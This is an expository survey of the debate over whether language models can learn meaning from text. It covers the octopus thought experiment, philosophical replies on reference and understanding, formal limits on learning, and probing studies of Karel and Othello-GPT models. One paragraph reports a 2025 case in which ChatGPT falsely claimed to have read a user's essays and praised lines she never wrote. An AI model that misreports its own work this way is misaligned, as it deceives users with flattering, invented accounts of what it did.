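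The pendulum example also shows a limit of this argument. In a circuit made of a coil and a capacitor, the charge oscillates according to the same equation as a pendulum with a small swing. Someone with only the numbers could reconstruct the motion perfectly and still not know whether it came from a pendulum or a circuit. Text might likewise give a model the whole pattern of relations among our concepts without revealing what the pattern is about.

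The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have drawn the same inferences from the word "water". But the word referred to H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other, as Mandelkern and Linzen explain in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). So the inferences can't determine what the word refers to.

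Piantadosi and Hill's partial answer is to compare the octopus to people who understood "water" long before they knew what it was made of. Learning its composition made their concept richer, but the word already had meaning for them. They think the octopus likewise has some parts of the concept and not others. This comparison overstates what the octopus has. A medieval villager who knew no chemistry could still find water when she was thirsty, and the girl who had only read about stamps could recognize the first one she saw because she knew what paper and glue look like. The octopus has no such starting point for any word. The conceptual-role view therefore gives good reason to think that a model can learn part of what words mean from text, but not to think that it lacks only a few details.

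A preference for simple theories might help a learner get from relations to the things themselves. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a short paper on teaching the debate, compares the octopus to early astronomers, who tried to predict the movements of lights they couldn't reach. Many theories fitted what they saw, and preferring simple ones helped them choose. The octopus could likewise choose the simplest theory of the world above the sea that explains the messages. The paper's questions for students suggest that the octopus might notice the messages changing after dark, or work out which words refer to tides by comparing the messages with the tides it observes.

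Daylight and tides are evidence from outside the cable, though, and a model trained only on strings has no such evidence. Preferring the simpler theory also doesn't help with the islanders who say "kiv" and "dor" for wet and dry days, because the theory that swaps the two meanings is just as simple as the correct one. The proposal works best for mathematics. Once someone knows how three relates to all the other numbers, there is arguably nothing more to know about which number it is. This may be why Bender and Koller's prediction about addition failed so soon. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* itself attributes the failure to something they overlooked, which is that a learner's built-in preferences can help it build a model of the world behind the data.

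### Several kinds of understanding

In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson ask what it takes to understand a man who approaches a door carrying something heavy, looks at a bystander and calls out, "Door!" A bystander who answers "Yes, it is" knows the word and what it refers to, but has missed the request. One who takes the load from him has misinterpreted what he said but still done something useful. Someone who has never seen a door might be able to use the word correctly throughout an essay.

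Sahlgren and Carlsson conclude that "understanding" covers several separate abilities. People can know how a word behaves in sentences, recognize the thing it names, grasp what a speaker wants, or carry out an instruction, and they can do some of these without the others. The "singleton fallacy" is the mistake of treating understanding as a single thing that a system either has or lacks. Sahlgren and Carlsson say a language model is built to learn how expressions combine with and replace one another, and they see no theoretical reason to deny that this knowledge is real understanding.

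If they are right, the octopus story is at most about reference. The octopus can't match "coconut" to a coconut, but he can still draw the right conclusions from sentences that contain the word. Parts of the story don't even test reference. Many fluent English speakers couldn't design a coconut catapult, which shows only that they have no experience with catapults. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* argues that a person might also fail to give a convincing answer about the bear, so failing the test doesn't show a lack of understanding.

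Bender and Koller can fairly reply that they said which kind of understanding they meant. They were objecting to researchers who wrote that a model "comprehends" a passage without explaining in what sense. A person who hears that a chatbot understood her lease will probably assume that it grasped what the landlord was trying to achieve, and not just how the clauses fit together. The charge of a singleton fallacy is fair against anyone who argues that models understand nothing in any sense, but Bender and Koller allow that BERT learned something about meaning.

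Sahlgren and Carlsson also charge that the criticism of language models amounts to dualism, the view that minds are separate from the physical world. Communication would be impossible, they argue, if a speaker's intents left no trace in language, because no listener could recover them. If intents do leave traces, a model can learn those traces. In their view, anyone who still insists that the meaning is missing seems to be placing it in a private inner space, from which a self looks out at the world and sends messages. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this picture the Cartesian theater.

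This charge is much weaker. The bystander hears "Door!" but also sees the load, the door and where the man is looking. Bender and Koller claim that text leaves out such evidence, and that could be true even if minds are nothing but brains. A trace also doesn't always identify its cause, as the case of "kiv" and "dor" shows.

The paper's most persuasive example is an imaginary robot doorman that runs on a future language model trained on both images and text. When a resident arrives with a stack of heavy boxes and shouts "Door!", the robot sees the boxes, works out that she needs help and opens the door. Sahlgren and Carlsson think it would be strange to deny that the robot understood her, and many people would agree. But the robot has a camera and can open doors, so the example is little evidence of what can be learned from text alone. Sahlgren and Carlsson also share much of Bender and Koller's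 view, conceding that a text-only model could not recognize a bear and that a language model "has no will or intent of its own".

### Reference inherited from other speakers

Most people can talk about Aristotle, though nobody alive has met him. In lectures published as *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers. Somebody names a baby, other people pick up the name from the parents, and it passes from speaker to speaker for centuries. When someone uses the name today, it refers to the person at the beginning of this chain, even if she knows next to nothing about him. A once-popular theory held instead that a speaker has some description in mind, such as "the teacher of Alexander the Great", and the name refers to whoever fits it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply Kripke's view to AI in *Making AI Intelligible*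 (2021).

Philosophers call views of this kind externalist because they hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Kripke required each person who learns a name to intend to use it for the same individual as the person she heard it from. If she hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, she starts a new chain.

Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate the view with Luke, a student in a logic class. He reads a single sentence about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts this to a friend. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke's message is about Peano and is clearly false, even though the only substantial thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. The description theory implies instead that the message is about Gödel, and true. By contrast, if ants at a picnic happened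 to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

The question is whether a language model is more like Luke or the ants. Bender and Koller stress that its training data contains only form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the data consists of words people have used to refer to things. That history may be enough to make the model's "Peano" refer to Peano, whether or not the model could trace it. They don't claim to have proved this. They think the answer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano, and they find the usual reasons for excluding the model unconvincing.

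They also ask readers to imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably say that Izzy, despite his isolation, has joined our community and is talking about Peano.

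Izzy is a better comparison for the octopus than Luke, who couldn't pick Peano out of a group of mathematicians but can pick out thousands of other things. Discussing the octopus in *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the ability to pick out a word's referent "an insane standard", and they are right about any single word. Many people use "elm" and "beech" without being able to tell the trees apart, and rely on experts to know the difference. It is less obvious that somebody could be in this position with every word at once, as the octopus and Izzy are. But Izzy is also a human being who wants to get out of a box, which may be why readers so readily count him as a speaker.

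Kripke's condition about intention is the most obvious obstacle. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such requirement must be light enough for a small child to meet, and they leave open whether a model could meet it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it can't, so they don't accept that acquiring words from a community's text is enough. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that Putnam, the other main source of the externalist view, also thought speakers need certain intentions to count as members of the community. If speakers do need such intentions, this reply to Bender and Koller works only if models can have at least minimal ones.

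Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history generally grounds its reference. History may explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but that would not explain what makes the word refer to anything at all.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in their longer answer to Mandelkern and Linzen, *On the referential capacity of language models*, first object that the argument covers only a small part of the vocabulary. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss names and words for natural kinds, such as "Peano", "water" and "elm". It is hard to say what object starts the chain for "democracy" or "love". "Here" refers to the speaker's location, but a language model doesn't clearly have a location in the relevant sense. The objection is correct, though the argument still covers a great many words.

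Baggio and Murphy also reject the externalist view itself. They quote the old philosophical slogan that words don't refer, people do. On their view, Luke's text and the ants' trail give a reader the same data, and the difference lies in the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something and interprets him accordingly. They imagine a model trained entirely on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences, and suppose it became as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They consider it obvious that this would have no philosophical significance.

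Mandelkern and Linzen could accept the case. No chain connects the ants' "Peano" with the mathematician, so the ant-trained model's words don't refer to him, while the ordinary model's may. But if the two sets of training text were identical, the two models could have the same weights and produce the same replies, even though only one model's words would refer to him. So reference in this sense makes no difference to what a model can do, and it wouldn't help the octopus with the catapult or the coconut.

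Mandelkern and Linzen say in a footnote that their question differs from Bender and Koller's. They ask whether a model's words refer to things, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words refer to. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke has learned almost nothing about him, so both sides could be right.

Baggio and Murphy don't side with Bender and Koller either. Suppose a model writes, falsely, that Peano taught in Bologna. If the sentence means nothing until somebody reads it, it is false only under a reader's interpretation, and Baggio and Murphy worry that this makes it harder to hold such text to account. They suggest that a model's summary of a physics paper can be *about* electrons without the model referring to electrons, because the same sentences from a person would be about electrons. This compromise is sensible because it allows people to call chatbots'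 claims true or false without first deciding whether a chatbot can refer.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* also bases reference on history, in this case the model's own training. Reference depends on whether training has selected internal states because they carry information about something and so help the model succeed. On this account, a body and a camera are neither necessary nor sufficient. A language model that merely translates English commands into motor commands for a robot gains no new ability to refer just because the robot moves. The account applies most easily to post-trained models, because human ratings supply a standard of success outside the text. Unlike Mandelkern and Linzen's view, it ties reference to something that affects how a model behaves.

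### Judging a system by what it does

Cappelen and Dever now think that the debate about reference starts in the wrong place. Philosophers have never agreed on how human words connect with the world, yet nobody doubts that people can talk about Paris. Cappelen and Dever want to treat ChatGPT the same way. When someone asks it for the capital of France and it answers "Paris", they take it as a plain observation that it understood the question and said something about Paris. They think a theory of meaning should explain how this is possible, and they would reject any theory that implies it didn't happen.

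They then add a series of links between mental abilities:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and therefore has beliefs about it.
- Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis.

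Cappelen and Dever's argument runs in nearly the opposite direction to Bender and Koller's. Both sides can accept that a system must be connected with the world in some way to understand language. Bender and Koller add that a text-only model has no such connection, and conclude that it doesn't understand. Cappelen and Dever add that ChatGPT does understand, and conclude that it must have the connection. Both arguments are valid, so the question is which added premise has better support. Cappelen and Dever say that hundreds of millions of people and billions of conversations support theirs, while the other side has the reactions of a few academics to "a weird little story about an octopus".

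They also criticize two common ways of dismissing language models. One is to call a chatbot "just autocomplete", but a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton and is still worth a hundred dollars. The other is to point to absurd mistakes, but children often give absurd answers and nobody concludes that they have no minds. Both criticisms are right. The first also applies to some uses of "synthetic text extruding machine". Even if the phrase accurately describes how a chatbot produces text, showing that the chatbot lacks understanding takes a further argument. Bender and Koller's 2020 paper offered one, about what information the training data contains, so the criticism doesn't apply to that paper.

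The number of users who believe that chatbots understand them is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. For most of history, nearly everyone who watched the sky believed that the sun went around the earth, but the earth's rotation also explains what they saw. Similarly, a user can see that an answer is relevant and correct. The chatbot may have understood her question, but there are other possible explanations.

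Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a conversation that shows how wrong such observations can be. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it would read them as an editor would, and after she sent a link it called the essay "a stunning piece". When she became suspicious, it assured her that it was reading every word. It had not retrieved them, and the lines it praised were not hers. For a while, anyone following the exchange could have "observed" ChatGPT reading the essays. Cappelen and Dever compare errors like this to human irrationality. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the main problem here is that a user can't tell from the conversation alone whether the chatbot has the ability she seems to be observing.

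Stone and Stojnić think that chatbots produce meaningful sentences. When Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", they count it as a true sentence of English with its ordinary meaning. But they call meaning "a low bar" that a sentence can clear without any beliefs or intentions behind it. If Stone and Stojnić are right, Cappelen and Dever can't infer a mind from a true answer as directly as they hope.

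In March 2025, Bender debated a less radical opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, at the Computer History Museum in California. Bubeck had been lead author of a paper that claimed to find "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in a language model. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), he said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". He thought that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, couldn't show it, and that a person has to interact with a system and probe how deep it can go. He also thought that understanding comes in degrees, and that language models are both parrot and spark.

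Bender answered that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, including access to the data that would help to check it. She said that a system's text responses to text may look like reasoning but only test how closely the system models its training data. She is right about access, because outsiders who don't know what is in the training data often can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen it. But the rest of her reply goes too far. If a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, the solution wasn't in its training data, and saying that it models that data well doesn't explain how it found the solution.

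Bubeck suggested that people might ask whether the chatbot had helped them understand more, instead of whether it understood. But a good textbook also helps people understand more, and nobody thinks a textbook understands anything. Probing the chatbot with follow-up questions is a better idea, because a textbook can't answer them, though people would still need to agree on which answers would count as evidence of understanding.

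*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* proposes defining understanding by an observer's judgment, much as some philosophers hold that a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Let *c* be a set of conditions, such as a type of task and a source of texts. A system understands language under *c* if its test results would make an average observer's confidence that it does so exceed some threshold. This definition makes people say exactly what they are testing. But it also relies on the average observer's judgment, and Bender's complaint is that fluent text misleads the average observer. Someone who agrees with her on this point has no reason to accept the definition.

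### Replies that reject the definition and replies that accept it

In their argument, Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between expressions and intents, and so between language and something outside it. Some critics reject this definition. Others agree that words must connect with the world, though not all of them require intents, and they deny that language models lack this connection.

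| Reply | Attitude to the definition | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Piantadosi and Hill | Reject | Much of meaning is a concept's role among other concepts |
| *The Singleton Fallacy* | Reject | Understanding is several abilities, and knowledge of structure is one |
| Bubeck | Reject | People judge understanding by probing a system |
| *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* | Accept | A learner that prefers simple theories might find the world behind the text |
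| Mandelkern and Linzen | Accept the need for reference | A model's words may refer because of their history |
| *The Vector Grounding Problem* | Accept the need for reference | Training can select internal states that carry information about things |
| Cappelen and Dever | Accept the need for reference | ChatGPT plainly talks about Paris, so it must have whatever connection that takes |

People who reject the definition agree with Bender and Koller about more of the facts than the tone of the debate suggests. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus couldn't find the coconut, and Sahlgren and Carlsson accept that a text-only model couldn't recognize a bear. They disagree largely about whether what such a system can still learn from text should be called meaning or understanding. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements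 about the nature of language and cognition. Experiments on language models are unlikely to settle those disagreements, but they could show how much a model can learn from text. Piantadosi and Hill call it an empirical question whether a system can discover conceptual roles by learning to predict text.

Some of the replies that accept the definition, or most of it, can't be tested either. Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is about where words come from, and two models could behave identically even if their words had different origins. Cappelen and Dever start from the success of ordinary conversations, so another success would add little. But the idea that a learner could use relations among words to find out what the words stand for can be tested. If that idea is right, a model that has read only text should need little or no help to match its words with colors, places or pictures of dogs.

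## What proofs and experiments show about learning meaning from text

Bender and Koller relied mostly on thought experiments. Since then, other researchers have proved theorems about what a learner could recover from text and examined trained networks to see what they did recover. The theorems and experiments mostly concern different questions, so they conflict less than people usually suggest by citing the theorems in support of Bender and Koller and the experiments against them.

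### What an ideal learner could infer from code

Unit tests, the lines of code that state what a program should output, complicate Bender and Koller's Java example. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much could be learned from such lines. They consider assertions, statements that two expressions have the same value, such as the Python line "assert x == 3" after "x = 3". Programmers mostly write true assertions, so a large collection of code contains many of them. To find the upper limit, they imagine a learner with better data than any real text. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets the right answer.

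The learner has to give each expression an internal representation, using a finite number of questions. It then has to tell from the representations alone whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

In plain arithmetic, emulation is possible. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each has the same value as "2+2". The first match is "4", so the learner stops there and represents "2+2" by the position of "4" in the list. It represents "3+1" by the same position and "2+3" by a different one. Merrill and colleagues prove that this method works for every language in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs.

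Most programming languages aren't like that, since the value of "x+6" depends on x. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages in which each program checks whether some number n is less than M, a secret number that differs from language to language and may be infinite. The learner has to determine when the check has the same value as "True". It can query n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and the answer may be yes every time. But it has to stop somewhere, and then it can't tell whether M is infinite or just larger than the largest n it tried. So no method of querying works for the whole family.

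The proof is sound, but its standard is very strict. A learner that is right about every number up to a trillion and wrong after that has failed. Merrill and colleagues point out in a footnote that if n has a known maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of a million. If n has no maximum, direct experience wouldn't help. A programmer who could run the check herself would see "True" for each n she tried, which is what the learner finds out by asking. She would also fail to find M, so the theorem is about learning from a finite number of examples, whether or not they are text.

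The positive result is limited, because the learner knows that "2+2" and "4" have the same value but not what that value is. Similarly, the eavesdropper can't learn whether "kiv" means a wet day by listening to the islanders. Merrill and colleagues agree with Bender and Koller that if meaning consists of picking out things in the world, a system with only text doesn't have it. They expect English to be harder to emulate than code, because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text, but they acknowledge that they "do not prove anything about natural languages".

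### How much one utterance reveals

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) ask how well anyone could infer a speaker's intent from her words alone. They measure uncertainty by entropy. A listener choosing between two equally likely possibilities has one bit of uncertainty, one choosing among four has two bits, and one who already knows the answer has none.

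Let M be the meaning the speaker intends, U her utterance and C the context, which covers everything else that she and the listener share. (Bender and Koller use the letters M and C for something else.) H(M | U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who has only the utterance. It has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who also knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes. People usually understand each other, so Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M | U, C) is small. If so, context would remove nearly all the uncertainty that the utterance alone leaves.

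Suppose Wittgenstein's builder could mean any of four equally likely things: bring a slab, bring a beam, watch out for a falling slab, or watch out for a falling beam. He shouts "Slab!", which leaves two possibilities. Anyone on the site can see whether a slab is slipping from the crane, and so can tell which he means. Someone who only reads the word in a transcript has one bit of uncertainty left and can do no better than guess, which will be right half the time.

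Cheng and Cotterell derive an upper limit on success from a standard result in information theory called Fano's inequality. If p is the probability of recovering the right meaning and |M| is the number of possible meanings, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability p. Since p is on both sides, we have to look for the largest value that satisfies the formula. In the builder's case H(M | U) is 1 and log₂ 3 is about 1.585. If p is 0.81, H₂(p) is about 0.70, and the right-hand side is 1 − 0.30/1.585, or about 0.81 again. So the bound allows a success rate of about 81 percent, though no reader can do better than 50.

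The bound is this generous because it depends only on the amount of uncertainty, not on how it is spread over the possible meanings. A reader who considered one meaning 81 percent likely and the other three about 6 percent each would also have one bit of uncertainty and would be right 81 percent of the time. A model that scores well below the bound may therefore already be doing as well as any reader could.

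Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each have a fixed meaning, and the other five change meaning with the context. The languages differ in how often speakers use each kind of symbol. Small networks learned from symbols paired with their meanings, without the contexts, and stayed below the bound in every language. They also stayed below it when the meanings were points in a square and the network only had to come close to the right one.

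Cheng and Cotterell then turned to Mandarin, in which speakers often leave out a pronoun, so that "Do you have chewing gum?" becomes "Have chewing gum?" They used about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, each with one pronoun, which was missing in 20.3 percent of lines. The task was to choose the right pronoun out of twelve. A rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" scores 85 percent, so it is right about a quarter of the time when the pronoun is missing. The bound is about 94 percent. They tried six models with 2 to 14 billion weights, three of them also trained on images, and none did much better than the rule.

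They suggest that viewers work out the missing pronoun from what they see on the screen and know about the characters. That is plausible, but the models received each line by itself. The bound is also based only on counts of thirteen forms, the twelve pronouns and the gap, so it leaves out clues in the rest of the line. In "Have chewing gum?", for example, the question mark makes "I" an unlikely subject, because people seldom ask others whether they themselves have gum.

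A third test used a game in which two people saw the same three colored squares, and one described a square so that the other could click on it. Cheng and Cotterell took 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They gave models only the description, such as "Darkish red", and trained decoders to estimate the color from the models' internal states. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true color, on a scale where each of three dimensions runs from 0 to 1. Every model scored below the bound of 70 percent. But the listener had an easier task, since she only had to choose between three squares in front of her, and nobody could tell the exact shade from "Darkish red" alone.

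The bound holds for any reader of a bare utterance, including a human one. A historian who finds a single line of a lost letter may have no idea what the writer wanted, but that doesn't mean she can't read the language. So the theorem gives no reason to think that models understand less than people who have the same text. It shows that text often leaves out information that a listener who was present would use, which supports Bender and Koller's point that the standing meaning of an expression doesn't determine the speaker's intent.

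Chatbots also get more than a bare utterance. They usually have all of the earlier conversation, which Cheng and Cotterell count as part of the context. How much context they still lack depends on the request. A chatbot may need little else to repair a program if the user pastes in the code and the error message, but if someone asks what his sister meant by "Fine, do what you want", most of the relevant context is outside the conversation.

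The bound also doesn't address the octopus's main problem, which is that it never gets utterances paired with their correct meanings. Cheng and Cotterell trained their decoders on such pairs. On the islanders' first island, "kiv" always means a wet day and "dor" a dry one, so the utterance leaves no uncertainty about the meaning and the bound allows a success rate of 100 percent, but the eavesdropper still can't tell which word means which. Cheng and Cotterell's title refers to learning a language from text, but their theorem is about interpreting single utterances and would apply equally to someone who already knew the language perfectly.

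### A network that learned what programs do

To find out what a real network has learned, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's internal numbers. If it predicts correctly on new cases, the numbers contain information about that fact. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses probes in what is probably the closest experiment so far to the Java test.

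Jin and Rinard's programs steer a robot called Karel around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The five commands are move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. In the training text, each program follows five examples of what the grid looks like before and after the program runs, written as strings of symbols. The text never includes the state of the grid between commands. A network with 350 million weights learned to predict the next token in this text and had no other training.

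For the first half of training, the network mostly produced repetitive programs, and about 10 percent of them were correct. Its programs then became more varied, but accuracy only reached 25 percent. Accuracy rose quickly in the last quarter of training, and by the end the network wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of the examples in a new test set. Some of the programs it had to write were shorter than any in the training text, so it could not have memorized them.

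Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing an obstacle, at each point as the network wrote a program. The best probe scored 82.3 percent on a combined measure. In the second half of training, the probes improved as the network got better at writing correct programs. The network's states also contained some information about commands it had not written yet, which is relevant to whether a model can plan what it writes.

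The network might store only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned how commands move the robot from the right answers it was trained on. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands mean. In one version, they swapped "turn left" and "turn right". In another, they scrambled all five commands, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward, for example. They then trained new probes on the same internal states to predict the robot's situation under the changed meanings. If the states contained only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

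| Type of probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, which is good evidence that the network's states reflect the real meanings. But the best probe still scored 76.1 percent with scrambled meanings that the network had never encountered. So most of the 82.3 percent can't count as evidence that the network represents the real meanings, and only the differences of about 2 to 12 points can. The differences were smaller for swapping left and right, which is not surprising. When no obstacles are in the way, that swap mirrors the robot's path, and a probe could work out the mirrored path from the real one.

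The experiment doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about the Java test, because its training text includes inputs and outputs, which they withheld in that test. It does count against their claim that a developer would have to equip a system to identify and interpret unit tests. Jin and Rinard's network wasn't equipped to do this. It learned to predict the grids as text, along with the programs, and in doing so learned a good deal about what the commands do. A critic can reply that the grids are only strings and that the network couldn't steer a real robot. This is correct, but Bender and Koller themselves defined the meaning of a Java program as a function from inputs to outputs, and those are often strings too.

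### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color, so one move can alter several parts of the board. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model reliably produces legal moves in new games, even though its training data included neither the rules nor any depiction of the board.

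Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that these probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for probes of an untrained network. At first, only fairly complex probes worked. Neel Nanda and colleagues then replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and simple linear probes got the error below 10 percent.

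A network might not use the information that a probe finds in it, so researchers also tried changing that information. When Li and colleagues edited the board position in Othello-GPT's internal states, the network produced moves that fit the edited board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reviews the follow-up studies and concludes that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Even single-layer networks represent the board, though less strongly than deeper ones.

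*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* denied that the text of language models rests on any model of the world. Othello-GPT shows that training on strings can produce such a model, but Othello is an easy case. A list of moves determines the position, every list in the training data is a legal game, and the rules never change. A page of English leaves most things unstated, and some of what it states may be false. The experiments therefore don't show how good a chatbot's model of everyday subjects, such as kitchens or marriages, is.

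Yuan and Søgaard think models trained on Othello also provide evidence against Bender and Koller's claims about grounding. They trained seven models on the game, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the largest set of computer-generated games, the models chose an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3 to 6 percent. They then compared the models using a translation-research method that lines up the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. They report up to 99 percent accuracy in what they call "unsupervised grounding", and describe it as a counterexample to the claim that a system trained on text alone can't answer questions about pictures.

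However, the method they describe aligns one model with another, and both have learned from the same kind of lists. Two eavesdroppers on the same island could agree perfectly about how "kiv" and "dor" are used without either of them knowing which means rain. Othello has a similar ambiguity. Rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged and every legal game legal, so randomly generated games can't show whether a token stands for the top left corner or the bottom right one. Researchers supply the link between tokens and squares when they train a probe on the correct squares. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which uses Othello-GPT as an example of understanding, explicitly includes this link in its analysis as a convention that assigns each token to a square.

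### Matching words with colors and pictures

Text also preserves much of the structure of color. Jin and Rinard cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which found that language models' representations of color words line up with a color space based on human perception. Roughly speaking, words for colors that look alike have similar representations. Similarly, a person blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue.

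A learner can know how colors relate to one another without knowing which word goes with which color. The patterns in the islanders' words and on the Othello board each fit the world equally well in two ways, but most patterns are less regular. Cats resemble dogs more than trucks, trucks resemble ships more than frogs, and with enough comparisons like these there may be only one good way to match the words to the things. A learner would need both words and pictures to compare, but it might not need to be told which word belongs to which picture. The learner in Bender and Koller's photograph test is in this situation, because it has text and pictures with no connections between them.

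Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, survey attempts at this kind of matching. Researchers measure how similar each pair of words is in a text model and how similar each pair of pictures is in an image model, then look for the pairing of words with pictures that makes the two sets of similarities agree best. With ten words and ten classes of pictures there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, and a computer can check them all. In 2025 Schnaus and colleagues did this and, in the best cases, got all ten right. They also built a system that sorts pictures into ten categories without any labeled examples. It was right 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

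Bender and Koller thought no system could pass the photograph test, and these results are the most direct evidence against that view. The text model and the image model were trained separately, and the relations among words were enough to find many of the right pictures. The evidence is limited because the method starts with ten words and ten classes that researchers already know to correspond, and with twenty of each there would be more than two quintillion possible pairings. The sorting system also got nearly half the pictures wrong, and neither experiment showed anything close to the ability to count the jumping dogs in a photograph.

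The text seems to contain enough structure to identify some words once a learner also has unlabeled pictures of the world. But the results don't show that text is enough by itself, because the pictures come from outside the text, and the octopus has nothing like them. The fifth premise is about expressions alone, so the results don't refute it, but it matters less in practice if so little has to be added.

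A few labeled examples make it much easier to match words with pictures. Aho and colleagues gave a program a small set of concepts whose words and pictures were already linked. The program then matched two new words with two new pictures by comparing them with the concepts it knew. It was correct around 80 percent of the time with about 21 known concepts, and around 90 percent of the time with 83. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. This supports Harnad's idea that someone with a small stock of grounded words can learn many others from their relations to those words. It also helps explain why engineers can attach an image-processing network to an already trained language model and get useful results by training on captioned pictures.

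Some researchers conclude from such matches that networks are converging on a fundamental level of reality, a view they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp accept that different networks share a structure but reject this explanation. The structure might come from the training methods, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth, where all the data originates. People also tend to photograph the kinds of things they write about, so text and pictures would agree even if both distorted the world. Some of the matches in the survey are also weak. In one comparison of two language models with brain recordings, the better model had a correlation of only about 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

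### How the tests of 2020 have fared

GPT-2 gave no useful advice for someone facing an angry bear with a few sticks. Chatbots in 2026 sensibly tell the person not to run, to back away slowly and to use the sticks to look bigger. They can also explain how to build a catapult for coconuts and suggest improvements to it. This is strong evidence against the expectation that an unfamiliar request would quickly expose a system like the octopus.

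Chatbots' success on the bear question is weaker evidence about learning from text alone, because current chatbots have gone through post-training and many have also been trained on images. The question and many discussions of it have been on the internet since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on them. That can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots also give sensible answers when someone replaces the bear with a swan and the sticks with an umbrella. But all these questions and answers are in words, so they don't test whether a model could pick out a bear.

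Bender and Koller also conceded that accurate translation learned without translated pairs would seem to contradict their conclusion. This is harder to check, because web text includes many translations, such as bilingual government sites, phrasebooks and novels in several languages. Language models now translate very well between many languages without needing a special collection of translated pairs, but they have still trained on the translations in web text. Their success therefore doesn't clearly meet Bender and Koller's condition.

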